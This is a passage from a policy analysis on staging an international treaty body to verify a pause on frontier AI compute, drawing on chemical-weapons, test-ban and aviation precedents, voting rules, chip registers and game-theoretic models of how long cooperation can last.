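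The September decision set the first deadlines, and the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) added the rest in November:

| Deadline | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2013 | Begin inspections | The first team arrived that day |
| 27 October 2013 | Inspect every declared site | Inspectors reached 21 of 23 |
| 1 November 2013 | Destroy equipment for making the weapons and filling munitions | Syria finished a day early |
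| 31 December 2013 | Ship out the most dangerous chemicals | The first shipment left on 7 January 2014 |
| 5 February 2014 | Ship out nearly all the others | The last shipment left on 23 June |
| 30 June 2014 | Destroy all the chemicals | The last destruction abroad ended in January 2016 |

Fighting kept the inspectors away from two sites. At one of them, near Aleppo, Syrian personnel filmed the buildings with sealed cameras that recorded the place and time, and the inspectors checked the footage afterwards. The method suited this site because Syria had reportedly abandoned it and the inspectors only had to confirm that it was empty and dismantled.

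Syria met the deadline for destroying equipment because workers could do it on the spot with simple tools. Moving the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared took longer because convoys had to cross a war zone to the port of Latakia, and other countries had to supply ships and treatment plants. An American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea by August 2014, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States treated most of the rest. A compute pause could follow the same order by first disconnecting the fast links between chips and later moving the chips to monitored sites.

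### The incomplete declaration

All those tonnages cover only what Syria declared. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a team to look for gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly over the following years. The team raised 26 issues, such as signs of nerve agents at places where Syria had reported none. Nineteen remained open when President Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW then estimated that more than 100 places beyond the declared sites might have been involved in the programme.

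Syria also kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah in March 2017, more than a year after the last declared chemicals were destroyed. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's vote.

The emergency operation still did a great deal of good, because the declared stock was large and Syria could no longer use it or lose it to an armed group. But the deadlines favored visible progress on the declared weapons, as they had in Iraq. An interim compute body could likewise report that it had sealed every declared chip while a hidden cluster kept running. Even a small undeclared amount of sarin can kill many people. A few hidden chips would matter less, but a hidden cluster of several thousand could still complete a forbidden run.

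### If the inspected states are the strongest ones

Iraq had lost a war and could not sell its oil, and Syria faced the threat of American air strikes and pressure from its main ally. UNMOVIC doubted that its power to go anywhere at any time would be a model for later inspections. Nobody could impose such terms on the United States or China, because each can veto a Security Council resolution, and threatening either with force would be more dangerous than most violations the threat was meant to stop. Inspections in either country would need its consent, whereas Iraq's were imposed under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

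Syria is also weaker evidence for interim staff than its timetable suggests, because the OPCW had already been inspecting for 16 years and had trained people, tested equipment, laboratories and a working council. Provisional application let its inspectors enter Syria two weeks earlier, but it could not have produced a trained inspectorate. A country joining an established compute treaty might admit inspectors just as quickly, but the treaty's first members would be closer to the situation in Iraq in 1991, when the inspection office had to borrow almost everything.

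Borrowing specialists would also be harder. Governments that had no dispute over Iraq's missile plants could lend experts on such plants, but many of the people who know the largest AI data centres work for American and Chinese companies. If the two governments lent those people to a neutral office, even honest experts could learn valuable secrets there. It might be safer for each government to inspect the other openly with its own officials, as Washington and Moscow did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The host would then know that the inspectors report to their own government, and could decide in advance what they may see.

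## Who does what: treaty bodies and member states at each stage

In agreements between two states, the two have nearly always inspected each other, as Washington and Moscow did. Agreements among many states have used an international organisation's inspectors about half the time. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, took these figures from an arms-control database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

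The database separates three kinds of inspector. Under the party-on-party model, states send their own officials to each other's sites. An agreement-established inspectorate belongs to an organisation created by the treaty, such as the OPCW. Under the delegated model, the parties assign inspections to an organisation that already exists, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the IAEA.

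In bilateral treaties, 95 percent of mechanisms used the party-on-party model and 4.9 percent used institutional inspectors. The institutional share was 47.4 percent in multilateral treaties. These percentages would fit 58 party-on-party mechanisms out of 61 in bilateral treaties and 18 institutional ones out of 38 in multilateral treaties. Both samples are small, and several mechanisms can come from the same treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a strong precedent for an AI inspectorate, although more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors.

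Their practical argument for a neutral secretariat is better. If each of $n$ members inspected all the others, they would need $n(n-1)$ separate arrangements. That is 2 for 2 members, 380 for 20, and 37,056 for the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments also find it harder to dismiss findings as politically motivated when they come from the secretariat rather than from another member.

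The best-known example of treaty parties inspecting each other would be hard to copy at a data centre. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors could weigh vehicles and x-ray some of them but could not enter the plant. That was enough because missiles are too big to leave unnoticed, but a finished AI model can leave by cable, so inspectors would have to know what happens inside the data centre.

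All the clauses in the database that protect national technical means come from bilateral treaties. Ten forbid interference with them and seven forbid concealment. FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the test-ban treaty's verification rules, explains that this multilateral treaty also recognises national technical means, although some states argued against this during the negotiations. The treaty is therefore a counterexample to Andersson Sundén and colleagues' conclusion that a multilateral AI treaty with room for such tools would be novel. Negotiators could copy its text, and Scher and colleagues cite its Article IV as a precedent for their own rule against interference.

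Institutional inspectors have used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on this finding in proposing a three-layer system for AI. In the first layer, a monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any readings that data centres volunteered. In the second, inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when a state asked or the data looked odd. In the third, an anomaly would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to accuse another.

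The proposal calls for one new organisation and has no stages, but its layers require different amounts of legal authority. A provisional organisation could run much of the monitoring network, as the test-ban commission runs its stations. It would need the host state's permission to visit, and automatic challenge inspections would require a treaty in force.

### Watching known chips and finding hidden ones

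Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the methods by task. (A GPU is the kind of chip most AI developers use.) They start from the rule that anyone with enough chips to break the agreement must be under its controls. They derive three tasks from this rule: stopping monitored data centres from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding existing undeclared chips.

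Koopmanschap and Barten then compared the methods in eight published proposals. The proposals focus mostly on data centres that inspectors already know about. If cameras, re-run workloads and the other checks at these sites all fail, someone can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring these sites is a solvable problem even if the cap is lowered, because each chip is monitored individually.

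They do not discuss who should operate the controls, but the methods limit who could. A treaty body could watch known data centres once their owners let it in. Tracking new chips depends on a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and the three makers of the special memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Their home governments would have to order them to cooperate, and the treaty body could then use serial numbers to track each chip from factory to data centre.

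Hidden chips are the hardest part. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78 percent) to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

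Satellites help detect only large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. One with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample.

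Any government or treaty body can buy satellite pictures without asking the host. Aircraft need access to the host's airspace, and checking electricity records requires help from its power companies. Below about 10,000 chips, then, outsiders depend on the host government unless they have a spy or a whistleblower. Even above that size, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a site that a government was hiding.

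They give no timetable or stages, apart from two remarks about the start. Most chips would come under control through declarations when the agreement began, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. If new chips were fully tracked from then on, the search for hidden chips would be needed only once, at the start. The heaviest investigative work would therefore come in the first months, when the treaty body would have the fewest staff, so governments would have to do most of it.

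### How the MIRI drafts divide the work

In both MIRI drafts, states search for chips and police their own citizens, while the treaty body sets the rules and receives the results. In Scher and colleagues' version, each state finds and consolidates its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, then sends the technical body a register of their locations, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. States update the register every 90 days. They also give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and the technical body must approve each move.

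National authorities have better tools than international staff for finding small clusters. They can demand sales records, pay owners to hand over chips, and send police to pose as black-market dealers. International staff would check samples of the sales records, interview some of the people involved, and accompany large shipments. In the September draft, inspectors from the International Superintelligence Agency would oversee each state's search, according to the notes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

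The November deadlines conflict. The agreement requires states to register all covered clusters within 120 days, but the report's appendix allows two years to find those with 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. In the meantime, the technical body would often have to judge whether a gap in the register came from cheating or a slow search.

Each state would also choose an agency to tell researchers what work is restricted and to punish those who break the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A national agency could keep in touch with most of the researchers at top companies, but it would have much more trouble noticing a few people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers.

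Governments would gather intelligence and pass on what they chose to a division of the treaty body. Neither draft gives the treaty body its own intelligence service. Scher and colleagues say that an international service good enough to reassure states would be unprecedented, and that governments already have strong reasons to watch each other. The treaty body would run a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and states would offer them asylum.

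The treaty body would have more authority over known data centres. It would choose the methods for checking what chips do, and could have the chips switched off if no method gave enough assurance. It could also allow more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites such as military data centres.

The drafts differ most over whose officials do the checking. Under Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the agency places its own auditors in organisations where forbidden research would be easy to hide. In the November draft, these auditors come from the United States and China. Under Article IV of the book's draft, the agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation, while the November draft's technical body shares it with both governments.

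The November draft also requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at any site that plans a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and both must approve the run in writing. On the report's assumptions, 16 H100s reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week. A modest university project in Brazil could therefore need a visit from officials of two foreign governments, either of which could block it.

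Penalties are also split, with states punishing people and companies and the council dealing with states. New Zealand prepared for its side of the nuclear test ban by passing the *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999*. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly or recklessly puts false information in a required document faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to NZ$100,000. A government could pass a similar law for chip declarations before a compute-pause treaty took effect, which would make the first register more reliable.

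MIRI's councils could demand more monitoring of a state, require it to give up hardware, or call for sanctions against it. The notes to Article XI from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compare these powers to those of the chemical weapons council, which can take serious cases to the UN General Assembly or to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

The complaints procedure is also slow compared with training. In the November draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. By the report's figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 28 hours. Cameras and power meters would have to detect such a run, because it could finish before the accused state even had to acknowledge a complaint.

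### The division stage by stage

None of these proposals assigns the work first to interim staff, then to a provisional organisation, and then to a formal one. The table below combines elements of the draft AI treaties and the older treaty bodies, and nobody has proposed it as a whole.

| Function | Interim staff | Provisional organisation | Formal organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States report voluntarily; staff write the forms and counting rules | Signatories file on common forms; the organisation queries gaps | States must file and must punish false reports; the secretariat checks them |
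| Chip register | Each state keeps its own; staff test a secure shared system | The organisation holds the shared register | The secretariat keeps the register and approves chip transfers |
| Inspections | States visit each other's sites by invitation; staff observe | The organisation trains inspectors and visits sites that states have opened | The secretariat inspects by right; the council handles challenge inspections |
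| Intelligence | States collect it and share what they choose | States collect it; a small vetted office receives it | States still collect most of it; the secretariat adds satellite pictures and whistleblowers' reports |
| Penalties | States apply their existing laws | States pass new laws; signatories can suspend a member's vote | States punish companies; the council acts against states |
| Thresholds | National leaders agree a temporary cap | Signatories change the cap on the organisation's advice | The director-general makes urgent changes; the council confirms or rejects them |
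| Hiring | Governments lend officials | The organisation hires on temporary contracts | The director-general hires permanent staff, including all inspectors |
| Money | Sponsoring governments pay | Signatories split an agreed budget | States parties owe dues under the treaty |

States keep intelligence and criminal law at every stage, because no treaty body in the older cases had spies or police. The treaty body can take over the register early, since holding it requires secure computers and trust but no right to enter buildings. It takes on inspections later and the setting of thresholds last. That order is awkward for a compute cap, because improvements in algorithms start to loosen the cap immediately. The temporary cap could include an automatic yearly cut, so that national leaders would not have to negotiate each cut.

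A provisional organisation could also handle questions between governments. Under the test-ban treaty, a state can ask another to explain a suspicious event before anyone requests an inspection. Open Nuclear Network (2024) warns that governments have not settled what the council and secretariat should do at this stage, and that states could misuse the procedure with vexatious requests. The signatories of a compute pause could work out their rules before the first serious accusation by practising on small discrepancies, such as a shipment that one country recorded and another did not.

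Hiring may cost more than negotiators expect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at \$80,000 to \$130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn \$500,000 to \$3 million. A hundred engineers at \$500,000 each would cost \$50 million a year, more than a third of the test-ban commission's budget. Most inspectors would not need an AI engineer's background, since counting chips and checking cables is ordinary technical work. But a few would have to recognise a disguised training run, and a company could easily hire them away.

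The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say makes it lose experience. A compute agency would probably do better with longer contracts and a waiting period before its inspectors could join a company they had inspected.

### Votes on a challenge inspection

The treaties and drafts differ on whether a challenge inspection goes ahead when a council is divided. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, vote to stop it within 12 hours. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting to let the inspection proceed. The accused state and the requesting state can't vote, so if both are on the council, nine of the other 39 members can ensure that the inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it.

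Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members approve it within 96 hours. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block an inspection by not approving it.

In MIRI's September draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the number of votes needed depends on how "majority" is read. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which would normally mean eight of 15. But the voting rules in Article III mention only a majority and set a quorum of ten. If that means a majority of those voting, six votes could be enough at a meeting of ten. The quorum also lets six opponents prevent a vote by staying away, so the five permanent members of the Security Council would need only one ally to do this.

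In the November draft, both the United States and China must agree.

| Council | Votes required | Fewest members that can prevent an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 41 members | 31 to stop it | 31 |
| Test ban, 51 members | 30 to approve it | 22 |
| September AI draft, 15 members | 8 to approve it, or as few as 6 if only those voting count | 6, by staying away |
| November AI draft, 2 members | 2 to approve it | 1 |

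Suppose a powerful country is under suspicion and each of the three larger councils splits evenly, with a third of its members supporting an inspection, a third opposing it and a third abstaining. The chemical weapons inspection would go ahead despite about 14 votes against it. The test-ban request would fail with 17 votes in favour, and the September AI council would reject its request on a five-to-five vote. In the November council, a suspected member could block an inspection by voting no.

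Even if a treaty makes inspections easy to request, states may not request them. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection. Requesting one means accusing another government, which is a hostile act, and it embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. This is why Andersson Sundén and colleagues want monitoring data to trigger inspections automatically.

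Automatic triggers for inspections would have to be very accurate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when data centres cooperated. That rate would mean about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs. Both MIRI drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, so false alarms could use up the limit in days. Ansari also found no published error rates for detecting training from electricity use. A provisional organisation could measure these rates on volunteered data centres before the alarms had legal force. At first, an alarm might lead to a request for the site's logs, with an inspection only if the logs didn't explain the alarm.

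A fixed inspection quota would suit the United States and China better than a vote. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites for the first three years, without the other's approval for each one. The MIRI drafts set 20 only as a maximum. If negotiators made some of those inspections a right, a suspected member of the November council could no longer block every request.

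Both drafts require the accused state to open the site within 24 hours, but also let it approve the inspection team. The treaty body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors, and it should settle them in advance. Otherwise a government could use up the 24 hours by objecting to inspectors.

Before the treaty enters into force, there is no council to vote, and there can still be none for a short time afterwards. The test-ban treaty text from the CTBTO allows the first conference of members to meet up to 30 days after the treaty takes effect, and that conference must elect the council. Yet Open Nuclear Network notes that the verification system is supposed to be ready on the first day. A provisional compute organisation could avoid this problem if each signatory consented in writing beforehand to a few inspections at named sites.

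### Protecting secrets without handing control to two states

The choice of inspectors also determines who learns what. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes direct verification, in which a state or an international body looks at the activity itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as a national regulator. States prefer direct verification when they are checking others, because the information is more reliable, and indirect verification when they are being inspected, because they can keep more secret. Civil aviation uses indirect verification, with international auditors checking whether governments have put the standards into law and are enforcing them.

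Indirect checks could work for early declarations but would not be enough for a pause between rivals. The United States would not accept a Chinese regulator's word that a military data centre was doing no training, nor would China accept an American regulator's. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI needs an international institution, but they say one is most useful when three or more states have complicated joint procedures.

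Some secrecy protects the pause itself, as well as companies and militaries. An inspector who reads a company's training code may learn how to train a strong model with fewer operations. If that knowledge spreads, developers everywhere could train stronger models without exceeding the cap.

MIRI's November draft protects poorly against this, because it sends everyone's information to the two governments best able to use it. A French company would have to show its code to officials from the home countries of its strongest competitors. The September agency would keep the code to itself, but its staff would come from many countries, and an intelligence service might recruit one of them. The agency is still safer for most states, because passing the code on would at least break its own rules.

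Harack and colleagues describe a way to check compliance while revealing less. While a data centre works, its equipment produces cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that can later confirm what the data were without revealing them. The operator later sends the encrypted data to a second data centre on neutral territory, where both sides have inspected the hardware. Software there confirms that the data match the codes and tests whether the work broke the rules. Both sides see the result without seeing each other's secrets, and the neutral site then deletes the data.

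No existing system does all this, though Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data centre computing within a few years of serious effort. States could start with the neutral site, which a provisional organisation might build and test before it had any right to inspect. The method covers only equipment the operator has connected to the system, so someone would still have to look for hidden chips.

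Ansari is less optimistic about timing. Of the 20 hardware methods he assesses, those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Chips that meter their own use, for instance, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, human inspectors would have to do much of the monitoring, and they would see more than a well-designed device would reveal.

Hardware controls can also shift power between states. Ansari warns that remote off-switches would concentrate control in the few countries that make advanced chips. The November draft allows switches that the council could use to disable chips when it can't verify compliance. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could together disable a third country's chips, but each could block the council from disabling its own.

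A shared key system would be fairer. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which chips need licences to keep running and several parties share the power to issue them. Suppose five governments each held part of the key and any three could issue a licence. No single government could shut down another's chips, and neither could the United States and China together. But those two also could not stop the other three from licensing a forbidden run, so the rule would have to balance both risks.

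A mixed arrangement seems best for human inspectors. American and Chinese officials could inspect each other's sites, while the treaty body's own inspectors could cover all other countries and report violations without handing over code. The treaty body's inspectors could also observe some of the American and Chinese inspections, which would give other governments a source of information other than the two strongest states. Washington and Beijing might resist this because they would reasonably worry about leaks, but they could limit the observers to counting chips and checking seals, which requires no access to code.

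## How long each stage can last, and what should end it

Most of the older treaty bodies had staff within about six months of signature, but inspections and permanent organisations took anywhere from weeks to decades to start. The table counts months from the day governments signed the founding text. For Iraq the count starts with the Security Council's resolution, and for Syria with its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

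| Case | First staff | Formal organisation | First inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, 1944 | 6 to 7 | 28 | Not part of its early work |
| Atomic energy, 1956 | Less than 9 | 9 | 62 to 74 |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | 1 | 52 | 53 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 6 | None after 362 | None after 362 |
| Iraq, 1991 | Less than 2 | None planned | 1.5 |
| Syria, 2013 | Already in post | Already open | 0.6 |

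Hiring was rarely the main cause of delay. The chemical weapons commission waited until month 46 for the 65th ratification, while recruiting and training inspectors took about seven months. The atomic agency took a long time to carry out its first inspection, mostly because of disagreement over what inspectors could do. Inspectors reached Iraq and Syria quickly because nobody had to wait for other countries' parliaments to ratify an agreement.

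A compute pause that followed the aviation timetable would have a permanent organisation after 28 months. That is soon enough only if the pause can last that long under temporary arrangements.

### Why a pause becomes harder to hold

Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance and then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. A country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme.

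Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If one advances and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the cost of development and the risk of catastrophe. Gan sets that risk at 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a shared pause to a race.

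Monitoring changes this by giving the cheat a chance of getting caught. Suppose evidence of cheating turns up at an average rate of $m$ times a month, and the other country has $w$ months in which a response would still help. The chance of escaping detection for that long is $e^{-mw}$, so pausing is at least as good as cheating when

$$2.5 \geq 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}), \quad\text{or}\quad mw \geq \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383.$$

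A shorter response time therefore requires more monitoring. But each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, and monitoring that produces $m$ findings a month subtracts $27m$ from that gain, so neither will accept more than $1.5/27 \approx 0.056$ findings a month. At that level the response time must be at least $0.383/0.056$, or about 6.9 months.

The response time, or how long it takes to catch up, shrinks as chips accumulate. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. The response time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. It falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, the burden of adequate monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause for either country.

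Several changes move that date:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| A response takes one month to organise | 14.8 |
| A response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
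| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research makes the pause less dangerous, and so more valuable to both sides. Gan's model stops applying at month 31.8 because it assumes a 36-month pause, and by then the planned restart would come before a side that cheated could catch up.

Delay is the most important factor for institutions. A council that needs two months to organise a response shortens the agreement by eight months, so clear rules for responding may be as valuable as better sensors.

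The dates deserve little weight. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, though in its central example the leader still reaches the final capability level first, at month 39.6. When Gan substitutes the much higher risks of the scenario the model is based on, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that a leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't believable.

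The model's standard for success is also low. Monitoring just strong enough to deter a rational government would catch only 32 percent of attempts to cheat in time. To keep an attempt's chance of success below 5 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.25 findings a month, 4.5 times the rate they would pay for. Anyone who thinks a single breakout could cause human extinction would want the 5 percent standard.

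The direction of the result is more reliable, because an interim arrangement will become less adequate over time as long as chips accumulate. Of the new permanent bodies in the first table, only the atomic agency opened before month 18.9, and it had no inspectors.

Gan counts time from the start of the pause, so one solution would be to build the organisation first and pause later, though that also has a drawback.

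### What governments could lose by waiting

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped to write its November agreement, rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

Three of the four reversible problems are political: company lobbying, refusal to accept foreign verification, and unwillingness to enforce the rules. The fourth is a loss of trust in the devices that monitor chips. The nearly irreversible problems are mostly technical, such as better algorithms and the training or release of a dangerous model. So if governments wait for the politics to improve, a pause may no longer be practical by then.

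If a dangerous model were trained, an inspectorate that had prepared for large training sites would have to search for very small sites. Training the model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy, because ordinary training spreads copies across many machines and the largest open models fit into about a terabyte.

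A fixed cap also becomes looser the longer the delay lasts. Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from threefold to 60-fold. At threefold, the cap would become about 13 times looser over aviation's 28-month wait. At 60-fold, it would become nearly eight times looser in six months, which is less time than the atomic agency needed to open.

The argument doesn't provide a deadline. Barnett says there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so he concludes that they should act early. But the same uncertainty means nobody can show that there is still time to act, or that waiting another year would be too late. A government that doubts the danger will see little reason to make large sacrifices on this basis.

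A government may accept small measures, and most of Barnett's proposals are small. Governments would find existing chips, put location trackers in new ones, keep chip production in a few countries, and exchange information about data centres. Barnett would also steer small customers towards renting chips in large data centres instead of buying them. All of this could begin before signature. If interim staff can't produce both a good list of chips and a complete inspection manual, they should start with the list, because they can write the manual later but may never find chips that have already scattered.

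### Deadlines by size of site

A first count of chips can also proceed in stages. Scher and colleagues' notes give an example in which owners would declare and centralise all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The agreement itself allows 120 days for everything. An appendix gives a third schedule, which starts with monitoring and leaves moving most of the chips until later.

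The next table sets the appendix's deadlines beside the time each size of site would need for a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the agreement's cap:

| H100-equivalents | Time to complete a forbidden run | Deadline for registering sites this large |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

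For sites of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls around when a site of that size could finish its first forbidden run. This is a sensible way to set deadlines, and negotiators could recalculate them whenever the cap changed. If the cap fell to a third of its original level, each run would take a third of the time, so the deadlines should be a third as long.

By the same test, the example in the notes is slow. A site with 100,000 chips could complete about 85 forbidden runs in 10 days. The example allows more time partly because owners would have to centralise their chips as well as declare them, and some would need new buildings. Separate deadlines would be safer, with inspectors arriving in the first days and the chips moving over the following months.

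Tiers suit a young organisation because most of the world's AI chips sit in relatively few large sites. A small staff could cover those first and take on smaller sites as it grew. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tiers also give people time to hide chips. The owner of 1,200 chips could split them into groups of fewer than 100 before day 10 and hope to avoid attention until year 2. The agreement forbids this, but inspectors would probably need sales records to detect the split.

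All three schedules begin when the agreement enters into force. If ratification took as long as it did for the aviation treaty, "day 1" would come 28 months after signature, and owners would have that long to move their chips. The deadlines for large sites should therefore apply provisionally and run from signature.

### What should trigger the next stage

Treaties have usually moved to the next stage once a set number of states or certain named states had ratified them, or on a set date. A treaty pausing AI compute could also use a successful test of its verification methods as a trigger.

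A count of ratifications is easy to check, and no single hostile government can block it. But it doesn't show which governments have joined or whether the inspectors are ready, as the chemical weapons secretariat found.

If the next stage can begin only after particular named states join, those states are certain to be included, but any one of them can delay or block it, as the nuclear test ban treaty's 44-state rule shows. A compute pause treaty should probably name only the United States and China.

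A fixed end date puts pressure on everyone, as the deadline for keeping a council seat did in the interim aviation agreement. But the date may arrive before the work is finished, and companies would know when to have their chips and staff ready for a race.

Testing verification is the best way to measure whether inspectors can do the job. Belfield's phases come close to doing this, since they end with trial audits to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features on chips. But he doesn't say what result would count as a pass, so someone would have to decide that.

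Suppose two governments hid forbidden training runs among the ordinary work of some volunteered data centres and asked inspectors to find them. If the inspectors found all of the first 29, the governments could be 95 percent confident that inspectors would catch at least 90 percent of similar runs, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. To show that they would catch at least 32 percent, the rate that deters cheating in Gan's example, the inspectors would need to find only three out of three. Governments should agree on the pass mark before the test, because otherwise one that wanted to delay could always call for another round of tests.

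Even a good test has limits, because a government that volunteers a data centre for testing is trying less hard to deceive than one that is cheating. Tests are therefore better suited to deciding when a less intrusive method can replace a more intrusive one, such as cameras replacing resident inspectors. Dates work better for opening temporary bodies, which must exist before anyone can run a test. The permanent organisation should start when the United States and China have both ratified the treaty, with a deadline for governments to decide what to do if either country hasn't.

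### How long the pause itself should last

The formal organisation also needs a trigger for allowing larger training runs to resume. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed past agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that set criteria for deciding that their purpose had been achieved. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may withdraw.

Finke recommends a pause of five years. Governments would found an organisation during that time to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

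The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed to research before they agreed on limits. Finke would have governments agree on limits first and then work out when to relax them, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion.

Leaving the conditions until later is reasonable because every obvious candidate has a flaw. A fixed date is easy to check but is unrelated to whether AI has become safer. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident on purpose. Approval by a council of experts might be a better guide to the danger, but governments could disagree with the experts about which dangers matter.

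Technical tests can also mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking. No tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the test being opened to anyone. An organisation that certified safety would need such open tests.

The weakest part of the plan is how it ends. Finke doesn't explain what happens if some governments want the two-year extension and others want to end the agreement. Since the agreement lasts five years, a government that wanted to race could probably refuse to extend it. MIRI's agreement instead continues by default until both founders agree to relax it or one of them leaves. That is safer if AI is still dangerous after five years, but it may discourage governments from joining. A possible compromise is to keep the cap in place for two more years unless a large majority, including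 both the United States and China, votes to lift it.

The notice periods also address different risks. Finke proposes the shorter one out of concern that a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre, which has been done in as little as four months. MIRI's twelve months give a departing country time to hand over or disable its chips. If the agreement covered every country able to build such a data centre, there would be little reason for the shorter period, and Finke would then drop the withdrawal clause altogether.

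In Gan's central example, cooperation would end more than three years before Finke's five years are up. Gan suggests tightening detection standards as a pause goes on, or restarting earlier, but does not model repeated renewals. Shorter terms would help only if a thorough inspection came before each renewal, because otherwise an undetected cheat would carry its head start into the next term.

### An illustrative timetable

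The timetable below combines these ideas as an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. Day 0 is when the United States, China and other governments sign the treaty. The timetable assumes that by then a few dozen officials on loan have spent some months writing forms, agreeing on how to count chips and having outside experts test the register's security.

| When | Who is at work | What happens |
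|---|---|---|
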